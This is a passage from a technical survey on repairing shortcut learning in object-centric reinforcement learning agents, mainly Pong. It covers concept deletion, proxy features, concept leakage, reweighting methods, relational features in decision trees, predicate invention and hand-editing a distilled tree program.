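Pruning made training faster. A guided agent took 7 hours and 35 minutes to train on average, an unguided one 12 hours and 27 minutes, and a pixel-based one 10 hours and 47 minutes. The difference was greatest in games with many objects, because the number of object pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. In Kangaroo, training time fell from more than 21 hours to 6, and in Seaquest from 25 to 9. The Pong repair took less than 6 hours on a machine with one consumer graphics card. OCAtari shortens these times because the agent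 doesn't have to find objects in an image.

### Letting a program choose what to hide

Deleting the opponent in Pong required someone who knew the game well, and the Boxing result suggests that experts do not always choose well what to delete. An older line of work left the choice to an algorithm. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Such an agent can learn to rely on a cue that is only a consequence of the expert's actions. For example, if the recordings of a driver include the brake light on the dashboard, the agent may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

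In one method, researchers trained a single network while randomly hiding parts of its input, and gave it a mask that marked which parts were visible. The network could then act under any mask without further training. To choose a mask, they either let the agent play under different ones and compared the rewards, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the masks led to different actions. One of their test games was Pong, with the agent's previous action displayed on the screen as a false cue.

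This avoids retraining the agent for every deletion one wants to try. But their method for Atari games used features that a network had extracted from the images, and these had no names for a person to check. Choosing deletions by reward also requires a situation in which following the wrong cue earns less reward. The original Pong has no such situation for the opponent's paddle, because following the opponent earns nearly as much as following the ball. A search would need something like LazyEnemy to tell the two apart, whereas an expert who understands the game can delete the opponent without it.

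### Agents that find their own objects

The agents described so far received their objects as input. Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBots that learn to find objects in the screen images. Their extractor learns without labels by reconstructing each image from a background and a set of separate objects. During training, it also uses the motion between frames to help locate the objects. A clustering step then sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker links each one to its position in the previous frame. The researchers distilled the trained network into a set of if-then rules instead of a tree, and the rules choose an action by majority vote.

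The experiment compared agents that used a full list of concepts with agents that used a pruned list. The scores below are for networks with two hidden layers and the rules distilled from them.

| Objects and policy | Pong, full list | Pong, pruned | Boxing, full list | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact objects, network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Exact objects, rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
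| Learned objects, network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Learned objects, rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Pong, pruning the concept list hardly changed how well the networks played, but it greatly improved the rules distilled from them. With the full list, networks that won comfortably were distilled into rules that won narrowly or lost, while the pruned list preserved most of the networks' skill. This is probably because the rules could include fewer irrelevant concepts, although the pattern does not hold for the smaller networks in every case. If so, deleting concepts may help readable agents as much during distillation as during training. In Boxing, pruning lowered every score in the table, in line with the earlier loss. Each score is an average over only five games, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap in the last row for Pong is much larger than the variation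 between games.

The extractor's mistakes also affected the two games differently. In Pong, it missed the ball most often, so the intended cue was again the less reliable one, as with the flicker on the original screen. The networks still did almost as well as with exact objects. In Boxing, the extractor was slightly more accurate overall, but the agents' performance dropped much more. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the extractor is too inaccurate in Boxing for a competitive agent.

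Deletion is also less reliable when the objects are learned, because the extractor can mislabel them. An expert who deletes the opponent removes whatever the extractor labels as the opponent. In Skiing, the extractor labelled many trees as the player, so deleting trees from that agent's input would have left many of them in.

Human labels can make the concepts more reliable, but collecting them takes work. *LICORICE* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by alternating between learning the concepts and learning the policy, and by requesting labels only for the examples likely to be most informative. It needed at most 500 labels in three environments and at most 5,000 in two more complex ones, with no loss of performance. Vision-language models, which can describe images in words, could replace the human annotators in some of these environments but made too many mistakes in others.

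## Why a shortcut can survive the deletion of its concept

Suppose an expert deletes the opponent's height from a Pong agent's input but overlooks the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is the agent's height minus the opponent's. If the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the distance is 24, the opponent must be at 100 − 24 = 76, so the agent can still work out the height the expert meant to remove. The shortcut of following the opponent doesn't even require this subtraction, because the agent only has to keep the distance small.

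A proxy is a remaining concept that carries the information of a deleted one. Some proxies determine the deleted value exactly, and a person can find them by algebra. Others only correlate with it, and these are harder to find because the correlation depends on what happens in the game.

### Proxies that give back the exact value

Let *p* be the height of the agent's paddle, *e* the opponent's and *b* the ball's. The concepts that Delfosse and colleagues provide in SCoBots reveal different amounts about *e*:

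| Remaining concept | Formula | What it reveals about *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Signed distance between the paddles | *d* = *p* − *e* | *e* = *p* − *d*, exactly |
| Midpoint of ball and opponent | *m* = (*b* + *e*)/2 | *e* = 2*m* − *b*, exactly |
| Straight-line distance between the paddles, with a fixed horizontal gap *w* | *r*² = *w*² + (*p* − *e*)² | *e* = *p* ± √(*r*² − *w*²), two candidates |
| Opponent's previous height | *e*′ | *e* to within one step's movement |
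| Opponent's vertical velocity | *e* − *e*′ | Only the last movement |

An agent can calculate the opponent's position from the ball's position and the midpoint between them. If the ball is at 80 and the midpoint is 78, the opponent is at 2 × 78 − 80 = 76. Less obviously, the opponent's velocity shows whether the ball is above or below it, because the built-in opponent always moves towards the ball's height.

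Exact proxies can also form chains. Derstroff and colleagues show that if an agent receives every position relative to one object, it can recover the displacement between any two others. With the agent's paddle as the reference,

(*e* − *p*) − (*b* − *p*) = *e* − *b*,

so deleting the distance between opponent and ball from such an input removes nothing. This format leaves out the paddle's own screen height, but any stationary object can restore it. If a score display always sits at height 10 and appears 90 pixels above the paddle, the paddle is at 100.

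The safest rule is to delete the object before the relation functions run. They then have only the remaining objects to work with, which gives

*I*(*e*; Γ̄) ≤ *I*(*e*; Ω̄).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The relational concepts Γ̄ cannot contain more information about the opponent than the remaining objects Ω̄ already do. The alternative is to delete the object's own properties, including its previous position, and every relation that uses the object. The list is long even in Pong, where four functions pair the opponent with each of the other two moving objects and three more give its speed, velocity and colour.

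A proxy does harm only if the policy uses it, which depends partly on the policy's form. A neural network can add and subtract its inputs, while an ordinary decision tree tests one concept at a time and can only approximate a difference with many small tests. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational concepts, their neural agents did significantly worse in one of nine games, and their trees did worse in six. If a height remains after the deletion, it is therefore more useful to a network than to a tree, but a remaining distance is useful to both.

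It also depends on what the agent happens to learn in training. Some of Derstroff and colleagues' agents received all positions relative to their own paddle, so their input included the distance between the paddles. Yet when the opponent became invisible, the simpler network still scored 18 and the transformer's score went from 13 to 14, while the scores of the same two networks with absolute coordinates collapsed. This is probably because the relative format also gives the ball's distance directly, which makes the intended cue as easy to use as the shortcut.

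*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) found a similar spread. Its agents scored a perfect 21 in the original Pong with each of six kinds of input. Against the lazy opponent, agents scored 20 when they saw the objects without the background, −4 when they saw ordinary game images, and −21 when they received a list of object properties. So a repair may still work when a proxy remains in the input, but whether it does is partly luck.

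### Proxies that are only correlated

Even after a complete deletion, the remaining objects may carry information about the deleted one. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues report a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A straight-line formula based on the ball's height therefore accounts for about 99.2% of the variation in the paddle's height (0.996² ≈ 0.992), so by this measure deleting the paddle removes almost no information about its height.

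The ball is a proxy for the deleted concept here, but the expert wanted a policy that relies on the ball. A proxy is harmful if it stops indicating the right action in the same situations as the deleted concept. The opponent's velocity is harmful in this sense because it stops being informative once the opponent stands still. Testing whether the remaining concepts can predict the deleted one would not distinguish the ball from the opponent's velocity.

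Research on classifiers calls a related problem leakage. In many concept bottlenecks, a network estimates the concepts from an image, and each estimate can encode information beyond the concept it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify the person in the image as male.

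*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In inter-concept leakage, the estimate of one concept contains information about another beyond what the true values contain. In task leakage, the estimate *Ĉ*ᵢ reveals more about the correct answer *Y* than the true concept *C*ᵢ does:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*).

Agents that read exact positions from the console's memory cannot have leakage in this narrow sense, because fixed formulas compute their concepts. Their proxies come from algebra or from regularities in the game. Agents that learn to find objects in images could have leakage, for instance if their estimate of the ball's height shifted slightly with the opponent's height.

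Researchers disagree about how bad leakage is. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that a concept should never contain information about other concepts, though it accepts that well-controlled task leakage can help when the concepts are insufficient. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is benign when the list of concepts is incomplete. For a repair, the stricter view seems right about any concept an expert deleted on purpose, since leakage would undo the deletion. The more lenient view has some merit in cases like Boxing, where the experts deleted information about movement that the agent probably needed.

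Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* looks for it in the concepts least related to the answer. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true values of these concepts and another to predict it from the model's estimates. If the second predicts better, the estimates must contain extra information about the answer.

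### Removal and retraining in image classifiers

The most detailed evidence on what happens after a deletion comes from image classifiers, not agents. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways removing concepts can go wrong. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, so the shortcut survives, or the model may have relied on the removed concepts so heavily that it performs badly without them.

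Their main example is Waterbirds, a data set with 4,795 training images for telling waterbirds from landbirds. All but 56 of the waterbirds appear against water and all but 184 of the landbirds against land, so the background works as a shortcut. A model that relies on the background has low worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies worst.

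Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of classifier, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200 concepts, and people inspect each one as a set of image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses roughly 10 to 30 concepts with names such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach". Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed spurious. In a separate experiment with Post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, marked them instead.

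The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, with standard deviations. Removal only cuts the marked concepts out of the decision. Plain retraining does the same and then trains the model further on the original images. CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, combines reweighting and augmentation.

| Method | PIP-Net, students | Post-hoc CBM, students | Post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5-turbo |
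|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 38.0 ± 5.5 |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 61.9 ± 15.8 |
| Augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 32.9 ± 6.7 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |

Removal helped PIP-Net a little and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. Post-hoc CBM had so few that it relied on the background and neglected the features of the birds, so it had little left to use after the removal. An unguided Pong agent has much the same problem when its opponent suddenly disappears.

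Plain retraining repaired some of this damage but also brought the shortcut back. The original Post-hoc CBM's five most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After removal and plain retraining, they included "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which indoor and outdoor scenes provide the shortcut, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

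This is unsurprising because the students could mark only the concepts that the model was using, and the full list of candidates contained many other words for the same backgrounds. The training images had not changed either, so any concept that tracked the background still improved accuracy on them. Deleting "lake" but keeping "water" leaves the shortcut available, as does deleting the opponent's height but keeping its distance.

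### How CBDebug weakens the correlation

CBDebug changes the training data so that the background predicts the answer less well. It first turns the feedback on concepts into labels for individual images. The model's own concept extractor scores every training image on each marked concept, which gives image *i* a list of scores *v*ᵢ, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

The next step is permutation weighting. CBDebug makes a second copy of the data and shuffles the answers *y* among the images, so that scores and answers no longer have anything to do with each other. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a pair (*v*, *y*) comes from the shuffled copy, and gives each image the weight

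*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*).

If the classifier is accurate and the copies are equally large, this is the frequency of the pair in the shuffled data divided by its frequency in the original data:

*u* = *p*(*v*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*v*, *y*).

Images that are rare because of the correlation therefore get large weights. If *v* were the true background, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a waterbird on water 0.27, and the correlation would disappear. Enouen and Galhotra report average weights of 7.1 and 0.6 for one student's markings. These weights raise the share of waterbirds among images with land backgrounds from 1.6% to about 9%, and lower it among images with water backgrounds from 85% to about 54%. Without the correlation, both shares would be 23%. Reweighting thus makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it, presumably because the concept scores measure the background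 only roughly.

Large weights can make training unstable by letting a few images dominate it. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights, which are mostly those that fit the shortcut. The probability of altering an image is the gap between its weight and the largest weight, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and, in most of the experiments, squared. For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes in patches that show marked concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of a marked concept at 25% strength. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water, which still shows a waterbird.

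After retraining with CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class in Waterbirds all described birds. But in CelebA, a set of portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the five most important concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

PIP-Net's gain of 7.5 points is larger than the variation between sessions. Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback, reached 75.4, so nearly half of the gain did not require an expert. Post-hoc CBM gained much more, 26.1 points, but its variation was also much larger. Reweighting alone did slightly better on average than the full method, but the experiment is too small to show which is better. There were three training runs per model, with two students for each. On average, the two students agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's concepts but only 51.4% of Post-hoc CBM's.

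GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts as spurious than the students did, and CBDebug worked about as well with its feedback as with theirs. On CelebA, the automated version raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, a loss of skill that a repair should avoid. The prompt made the marking easy because it defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the answer through bias in the data. That rule separates birds from backgrounds well, but it would help less in Pong, where the opponent's paddle is as much a part of the game as the ball and finding the shortcut requires knowing how the opponent moves.

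### What carries over to agents

Agents can have both failures, but permutation weighting does not transfer to them directly. Weighting can only help if the data include examples in which the two cues disagree. Waterbirds contained 240 images in which the bird and the background disagreed, but in the original Pong the two cues rarely lead to clearly different moves.

The weighting would also have the wrong goal. A bird's class should not depend on the background, but the right move in Pong depends on the ball and therefore correlates with the opponent's height, even for a perfect player. Making the agent's moves independent of the opponent's height would penalise good play. When the agent is positioning its paddle, its move should be independent of the opponent only across moments with the same ball position and the same agent paddle position.

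An agent also has no fixed data set. Its own actions determine which situations it meets, so weights based on the old policy's games may not suit the new policy. And the game supplies rewards instead of correct answers.

The closest counterpart of reweighting is training on an altered game such as LazyEnemy, which breaks the correlation between the two cues. Mixing original and altered games would let a researcher choose how often the correlation breaks, much as *u* does for images. Blüml and colleagues report that agents train as fast on such variants as on the original games, because overwriting the console's memory takes almost no time. An altered game also weakens every proxy that depends on the opponent following the ball, including ones nobody has listed.

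Augmentation is harder to use here than with photographs, where adding bamboo does not change the bird. Placing the opponent's paddle at random heights would break the correlation, but it would also change which shots the opponent returns.

A deleted cue can also affect an agent through another agent's actions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pixel-based Pong agents on games played by a skilled demonstrator. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but a mask hid the opponent's side and the scores from the learners. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and could not reach it. With the opponent hidden, shots to the centre therefore looked better than they were.

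After a million steps, two learners trained on these games with versions of the standard DQN algorithm scored −20.8 and −20.4, about the same as random play. A DQN agent that learned from its own masked games also scored −20.8, but Li and colleagues note that such agents usually begin to improve after about 3 million steps. So an agent that seems unable to play without a deleted cue may just need more training.

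Li and colleagues' own algorithm, Causal-DQN, scored 21.0 with the same mask and the same demonstrator. At each step, it updates its estimate for the demonstrator's action in the usual way. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next situation:

*target* = *y* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, ·) for the demonstrator's action,
*target* = *a* + *γ* min over *s*′ of max *Q*(*s*′, ·) for any other action.

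Here *y* is the observed reward, *a* the lowest possible reward, *s*′ the next situation, *γ* the discount on later rewards, and *Q* the estimated total reward. This caution keeps the learner from overrating actions whose success may have depended on something it cannot observe.

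## Adding relational features for the intended cue

Deleting the opponent from a Pong agent's input leaves the ball's position available, but the agent still has to compare it with the paddle's. A neural network can learn to compute the difference between the two heights. An ordinary decision tree tests one height at a time, and neither height alone shows whether the ball is above the paddle. Repairing a tree therefore often requires adding a feature that expresses the intended cue directly, such as the difference in height, as well as deleting the shortcut.

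### One test or a staircase

Let *b* be the ball's distance from the top of the screen and *p* the paddle's. The rule "move up when the ball is above my paddle" then applies when *b* − *p* < 0. A tree that has *b* − *p* as a feature needs one test to apply this rule.

Now suppose each test in the tree can use only *b* or only *p*. If we plot *p* against *b*, the rule's boundary is a diagonal, but each test can only draw a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. For example, it can divide the paddle's range into equal bands and compare the ball with the middle of whichever band the paddle is in. If the paddle is between 90 and 106, the tree moves up when *b* is less than 98. With the paddle at 91 and the ball at 96, the tree wrongly moves up, even though the ball is slightly below the paddle.

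With bands 2*δ* wide, the tree errs only when the ball and the paddle are within *δ* pixels of each other. Separating *k* bands takes *k* − 1 tests, and each band needs one more, which makes 2*k* − 1. Heights in Pong vary over about 156 pixels, so the number of tests is

2 × ⌈156 / 2*δ*⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Largest error allowed | Tests on single heights | Tests on the difference |
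|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels (half a paddle) | 19 | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 39 | 1 |
| 1.5 pixels (to hit with a three-pixel strip) | 103 | 1 |

A cleverer arrangement would not help, because each leaf of the tree covers a rectangle on the chart, and a rectangle that follows the diagonal for more than 2*δ* includes cases where the opposite move is clearly correct.

Each decision passes through only a few of these tests, about five in the 19-test tree if it is well balanced. But someone checking the policy has to read all 19 to see that together they make the agent follow the ball, and someone editing it has to change them consistently.

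### What trees lose without relations

In one of two experiments that support this, Delfosse and colleagues removed relations from SCoBots, which hurt the trees' performance in six of nine games but the networks' only in Seaquest. The Seaquest loss is odd because the guided agent there already played without relations, so the comparison may have used a different set of concepts.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the point in the opposite way, by adding relations. Their method, INTERPRETER, fits small trees to a trained network's actions and turns the trees into Python programs. Besides tests on single features, the trees can use oblique tests, which compare a combination of features with a threshold. In INTERPRETER, the combination is always one feature minus another. Plots of a trained network's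 decisions in Pong showed why both kinds of test are useful, since some boundaries between actions were diagonal and others were parallel to an axis.

On the Atari games, no tree restricted to single-feature tests came close to its oracle, even with many nodes. Oblique trees of up to 64 nodes matched or beat their oracles in six of eight games. As the paper counts nodes, a 64-node tree has 32 leaves and 31 tests. A tree that used all 31 tests on the Pong staircase could keep the error to about 5 pixels, which is accurate enough to return most balls but not to aim with the edge of the paddle. It would have no tests left for anything else.

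Differences of two features are not always enough. No oblique tree matched the oracle in Tennis, or on two simulated walking and hopping robots. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves, but these reached only 56% of the teacher's reward on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, and 46% on another, Walker2d. They attribute this to the leaf limit, but missing relations could also be part of the problem. They describe fitting the trees to the recorded states and do not mention adding differences, and Kohler and colleagues' much smaller oblique trees had matched their oracle on HalfCheetah.

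Oblique tests also make a tree somewhat harder to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite user studies in which people understood plain trees more easily than models that involve equations, and they class oblique trees with the latter. The loss seems small when the test is about distance along one axis. "The ball is more than 4 pixels above the paddle" is an oblique test, and it is easier to understand than the staircase of single-feature tests that would replace it.

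### The cost of taking every difference

INTERPRETER computes the differences between all pairs of features, and the tree-fitting algorithm, rather than a person, selects which differences to use. With *p* features, there are *p*(*p* − 1)/2 pairs, so the input grows roughly with the square of *p*.

In Seaquest, 172 features produce 14,706 pairwise differences. INTERPRETER collects up to 100,000 game situations per run, so the differences alone would take about 12 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. The program ran out of memory in Seaquest, Kangaroo and Space Invaders.

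Kohler and colleagues masked features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong and the coordinates of the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, this cut the number of features from 172 to 54 and the number of pairwise differences between them from 14,706 to 1,431. Scores rose substantially, but the paper assigns crashed runs the score of random play, so part of the gain comes from runs that used to crash and now finish.

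Masking is harmless only while the masked features stay constant. Suppose a ladder in Kangaroo always stands at horizontal position 132. The test *player.x − ladder.x > 0* then gives the same result as *player.x > 132* in every recorded situation, so the tree can omit the ladder's position. If a variant moves the ladder to 80, the program still steers the kangaroo to 132. In effect, masking has created a shortcut, because the agent relies on a screen position that only happened to match the ladder's. A reader could easily miss this shortcut, since the number 132 appears in the program without any mention of a ladder.

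Keeping the ladder's position in the input would not solve this by itself. The two tests divide the training data identically, so nothing in the data would lead the algorithm to choose the one that uses the ladder's position. Either the ladder has to move during training, or a person has to write the relational test. At the least, the check for constant features should cover the variants as well as the original game.

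Someone who knows the intended cue can avoid most of the growth in the number of features. If each object in Seaquest contributes its current and previous coordinates, 172 numbers describe 43 objects. Including all pairwise differences between those numbers would add 14,706 features, while including only the distances from the player to each other object along both axes would add 84. The smaller set leaves out relations such as the distance between a shark and a diver, but a person can add these by name if the agent turns out to need them.

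### Which relations to try first

The signed distance along one axis is the natural first choice. Delfosse and colleagues' experts kept it in eight of the nine games, while they kept velocity in four, speed in two and the predicted trajectory only in Tennis. These counts reflect the experts' judgement, since nobody measured what each relation contributed. The order still makes sense, because the agent can tell from the sign which way to move. The straight-line distance, which the experts dropped in every game, is the same whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

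Velocity is the next feature to consider, for games in which the right move depends on where an object is heading. It is the difference between two positions, so oblique trees can represent it without a separate feature if the input includes previous positions.

A trajectory is more demanding. Suppose the ball is at height 80, 40 pixels to the left of the agent's paddle, and moves 4 pixels right and 2 pixels down per step. It will reach the paddle in 10 steps, at height 100. If the paddle is at 95, the distance rule says to move up, because the ball is currently above it, but the ball will arrive below it. The landing height is

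*b* + *v*ᵧ × (horizontal gap) / *v*ₓ,

which involves a product and a quotient, so no single difference can express it, and someone has to write the function. A version for Pong would also have to handle bounces off the walls. It may not be worth the trouble there, since the guided SCoBots won comfortably with distances and velocities.

### New relations can bring new shortcuts

The test that revealed the Pong shortcut used a relational feature, the vertical distance between the two paddles. The same function gives the intended cue when applied to a different pair of objects. A new relation should therefore apply only to the objects it is meant for.

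Adding the right relation does not remove the wrong feature. The vertical distance between paddle and ball was the most important feature in INTERPRETER's small Pong trees. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues print uses this distance repeatedly but still tests the opponent's vertical position. Adding the distance made the intended cue usable, but the opponent's position remained useful enough for the algorithm to include it.

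Computing every difference also creates many meaningless candidates. Three of the twelve differences in the printed Seaquest program mix a horizontal position with a vertical one. One test, for example, subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's current height. Such a test may have helped to predict the oracle's actions in the recorded games, but we have no reason to expect it to keep working when the game changes. Allowing only differences along the same axis would rule these out without making the program harder to read.

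### Relations found by a program

In the methods so far, the relations come from a person or from a list of all differences. The alternative is to generate them automatically, which researchers in logic call predicate invention. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of some objects.

*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for logic policies that starts with two general measures, the distance and the direction between objects. The method divides each measure into narrow ranges and treats every range as a candidate feature, such as "the enemy is between 4% and 5% of the maximum distance away". In Getout, a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, this produced more than 800 candidates.

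To choose among them, EXPIL looks at recorded play by a trained agent and gives each candidate two scores for each action:

A candidate's *necessity* is its average truth when the agent took the action, and its *sufficiency* is its average falsity when the agent took another action.

Only about 1 to 2% of the Getout candidates had a necessity above 0.1. The program then joins neighbouring ranges and discards the least useful pieces. The policy timed its jumps using one of the resulting relations, which holds when the enemy is between 4% and 8% of the maximum distance away.

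Sha and colleagues compared EXPIL with a pixel-free neural agent trained with PPO and with NUDGE, an earlier method for learning logic policies. They gave NUDGE no game-specific relations.

| Game | NUDGE without its relations | Neural agent | EXPIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −26.1 | 3.8 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Loot | −0.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Threefish | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The invented relations replaced much of what an expert would otherwise write. But the scoring has a serious weakness for repair, because it measures how well a relation predicts the trained agent's actions. If that agent played Pong by following the opponent, "the opponent's paddle is above mine" would predict its moves at least as well as "the ball is above mine". EXPIL could then name the shortcut and add it to the rules. Recording play on a variant such as LazyEnemy would not help if the recorded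 agent still followed the opponent. The recordings would have to come from a player that uses the ball.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) learns what each relation means in a particular game from reward instead of by copying an agent. A language model supplies the list of relations and the rules. In Kangaroo, for example, being "left of" a ladder matters only on the same floor, while in Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth.

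For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A language model writes a generic version of the relation as code. Training rewards the agent for playing well and penalises differences between the network's output and the generic version's over a grid of 49 by 49 offsets. The penalty can fade over time. The scores below come from simplified games without enemies, in which the agents used only logic rules.

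| How the relations got their meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote them | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o wrote them | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model nor the reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the agent with expert-written relations. The results were less favourable in the full game with enemies, where a neural network shared control with the rules. GRAIL with Claude had the highest score in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the expert-written agent. In Seaquest, the expert-written agent scored highest but never completed a full rescue of six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed about one per game.

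Some learned relations were also wrong. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was true for positions beside a different ladder on another floor, and "on the ladder" favoured the top floor even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues attribute the second error to the large reward for reaching the top. A rule that uses such a relation looks correct to a reader because the shortcut is in the relation's learned meaning. The paper uses a good check for this, which is to plot where the relation is true as the player moves around the screen and compare that with the relation's name.

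It can also be hard to tell what invented relations mean in robot planning. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) gives the relations it invents labels such as "P2_1", which a person can interpret only through the actions that require or change them. *SkillWrapper* (2025) points out that recent methods based on language models produce relations people can read directly. However, a readable name doesn't guarantee the right meaning, as the ladders in Kangaroo showed.

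*Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents a method that invents predicates while an agent explores and uses them in rules that predict the effects of the agent's actions. The method still depends on hand-written basic predicates. As a next step, the paper proposes that the agent deliberately bring about a rule's conditions and check whether the rule holds. For a Pong agent, this would mean seeking out moments when the ball and the opponent's paddle are at clearly different heights, which are rare in the original game.

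## Editing a tree program by hand

Anyone who can read a policy as a short program can also repair it in a text editor without retraining it. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues removed a shortcut from a Pong program by changing the name of one object in one line. They also edited programs for other purposes, adding a rule to a Seaquest program so that the submarine brings divers to the surface and joining two programs to improve a Tennis agent.

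### From a network to a program

Researchers were copying networks into readable programs before the Atari work. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide a search for programs that drive a simulated race car. The programs did not perform as well as the network, but they drove more smoothly and transferred better to unfamiliar tracks. The search needed a handwritten sketch, a grammar that limits what the programs can contain. A sketch could rule out a known shortcut, because the search cannot produce a program that uses a cue the grammar leaves out.

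INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, does not need a sketch. It works as follows:

1. The oracle plays the game, and the method records 10,000 situations together with the oracle's actions.
2. A standard tree-fitting algorithm, CART, fits a tree to these records. The tree can have at most *K* leaves, and its tests can use single features or differences between two features.
3. The new tree plays for another 10,000 steps. The method records what the oracle would have done in each situation, adds this to the earlier records, and fits the next tree to all of them.
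4. After ten trees, the method compares their scores in the game and keeps the best one.
5. It converts the tests of that tree into Python `if` statements and merges redundant branches.

The third step lets the tree learn from its own mistakes, as in VIPER. Both methods can also give more weight to situations in which a bad choice is costly. The weight is the gap between the average action and the worst one,

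*w*(*s*) = mean over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q* is the total reward the oracle expects after action *a* in situation *s*. In the experiments the weighting made no visible difference.

The limit on leaves matters more for editing, since a tree doesn't stay small by itself. When Ringer and Tokic allowed 1,024 leaves, even the tree for CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, grew much larger than necessary.

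Merging makes the program shorter without changing what it does. If one test leads to "stay" and the test below it leads to either "stay" or "up", a single line with `and` can replace both. The printed Pong program contains one such merger. Undoing it gives seven tests and eight leaves, which the paper counts as 16 nodes. Once the oracle exists, the whole distillation takes a few minutes on a laptop processor.

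### The edit in Pong

With shorter names, and with the moves in place of the console's labels for them, the program is:

```python
d = paddle.y - ball.y

if d <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61:      move = UP
    elif d <= -0.81:         move = DOWN
    else:                    move = STAY
elif ball.x <= 0.05:
    if opponent.y <= 0.25:   move = DOWN   # the line to edit
    else:                    move = UP
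elif ball.x - ball.y > -0.20 and d > -0.43:
    move = UP
else:
    move = STAY
```

It scores 15.5, slightly above the human reference of 14.6. Heights are measured downwards, and the program uses rescaled positions, so *d* need not be zero when the paddle is level with the ball. At that point *d* is probably around −0.6, because the program tends to hold the paddle still near that value.

One of the six tests depends on the opponent's height. It applies only while the ball is in the left part of the screen and the paddle is not far above the ball. The program then moves its paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low, rather than simply lining it up with the opponent's. It isn't obvious why this helps, but the move can change when the opponent stops following the ball.

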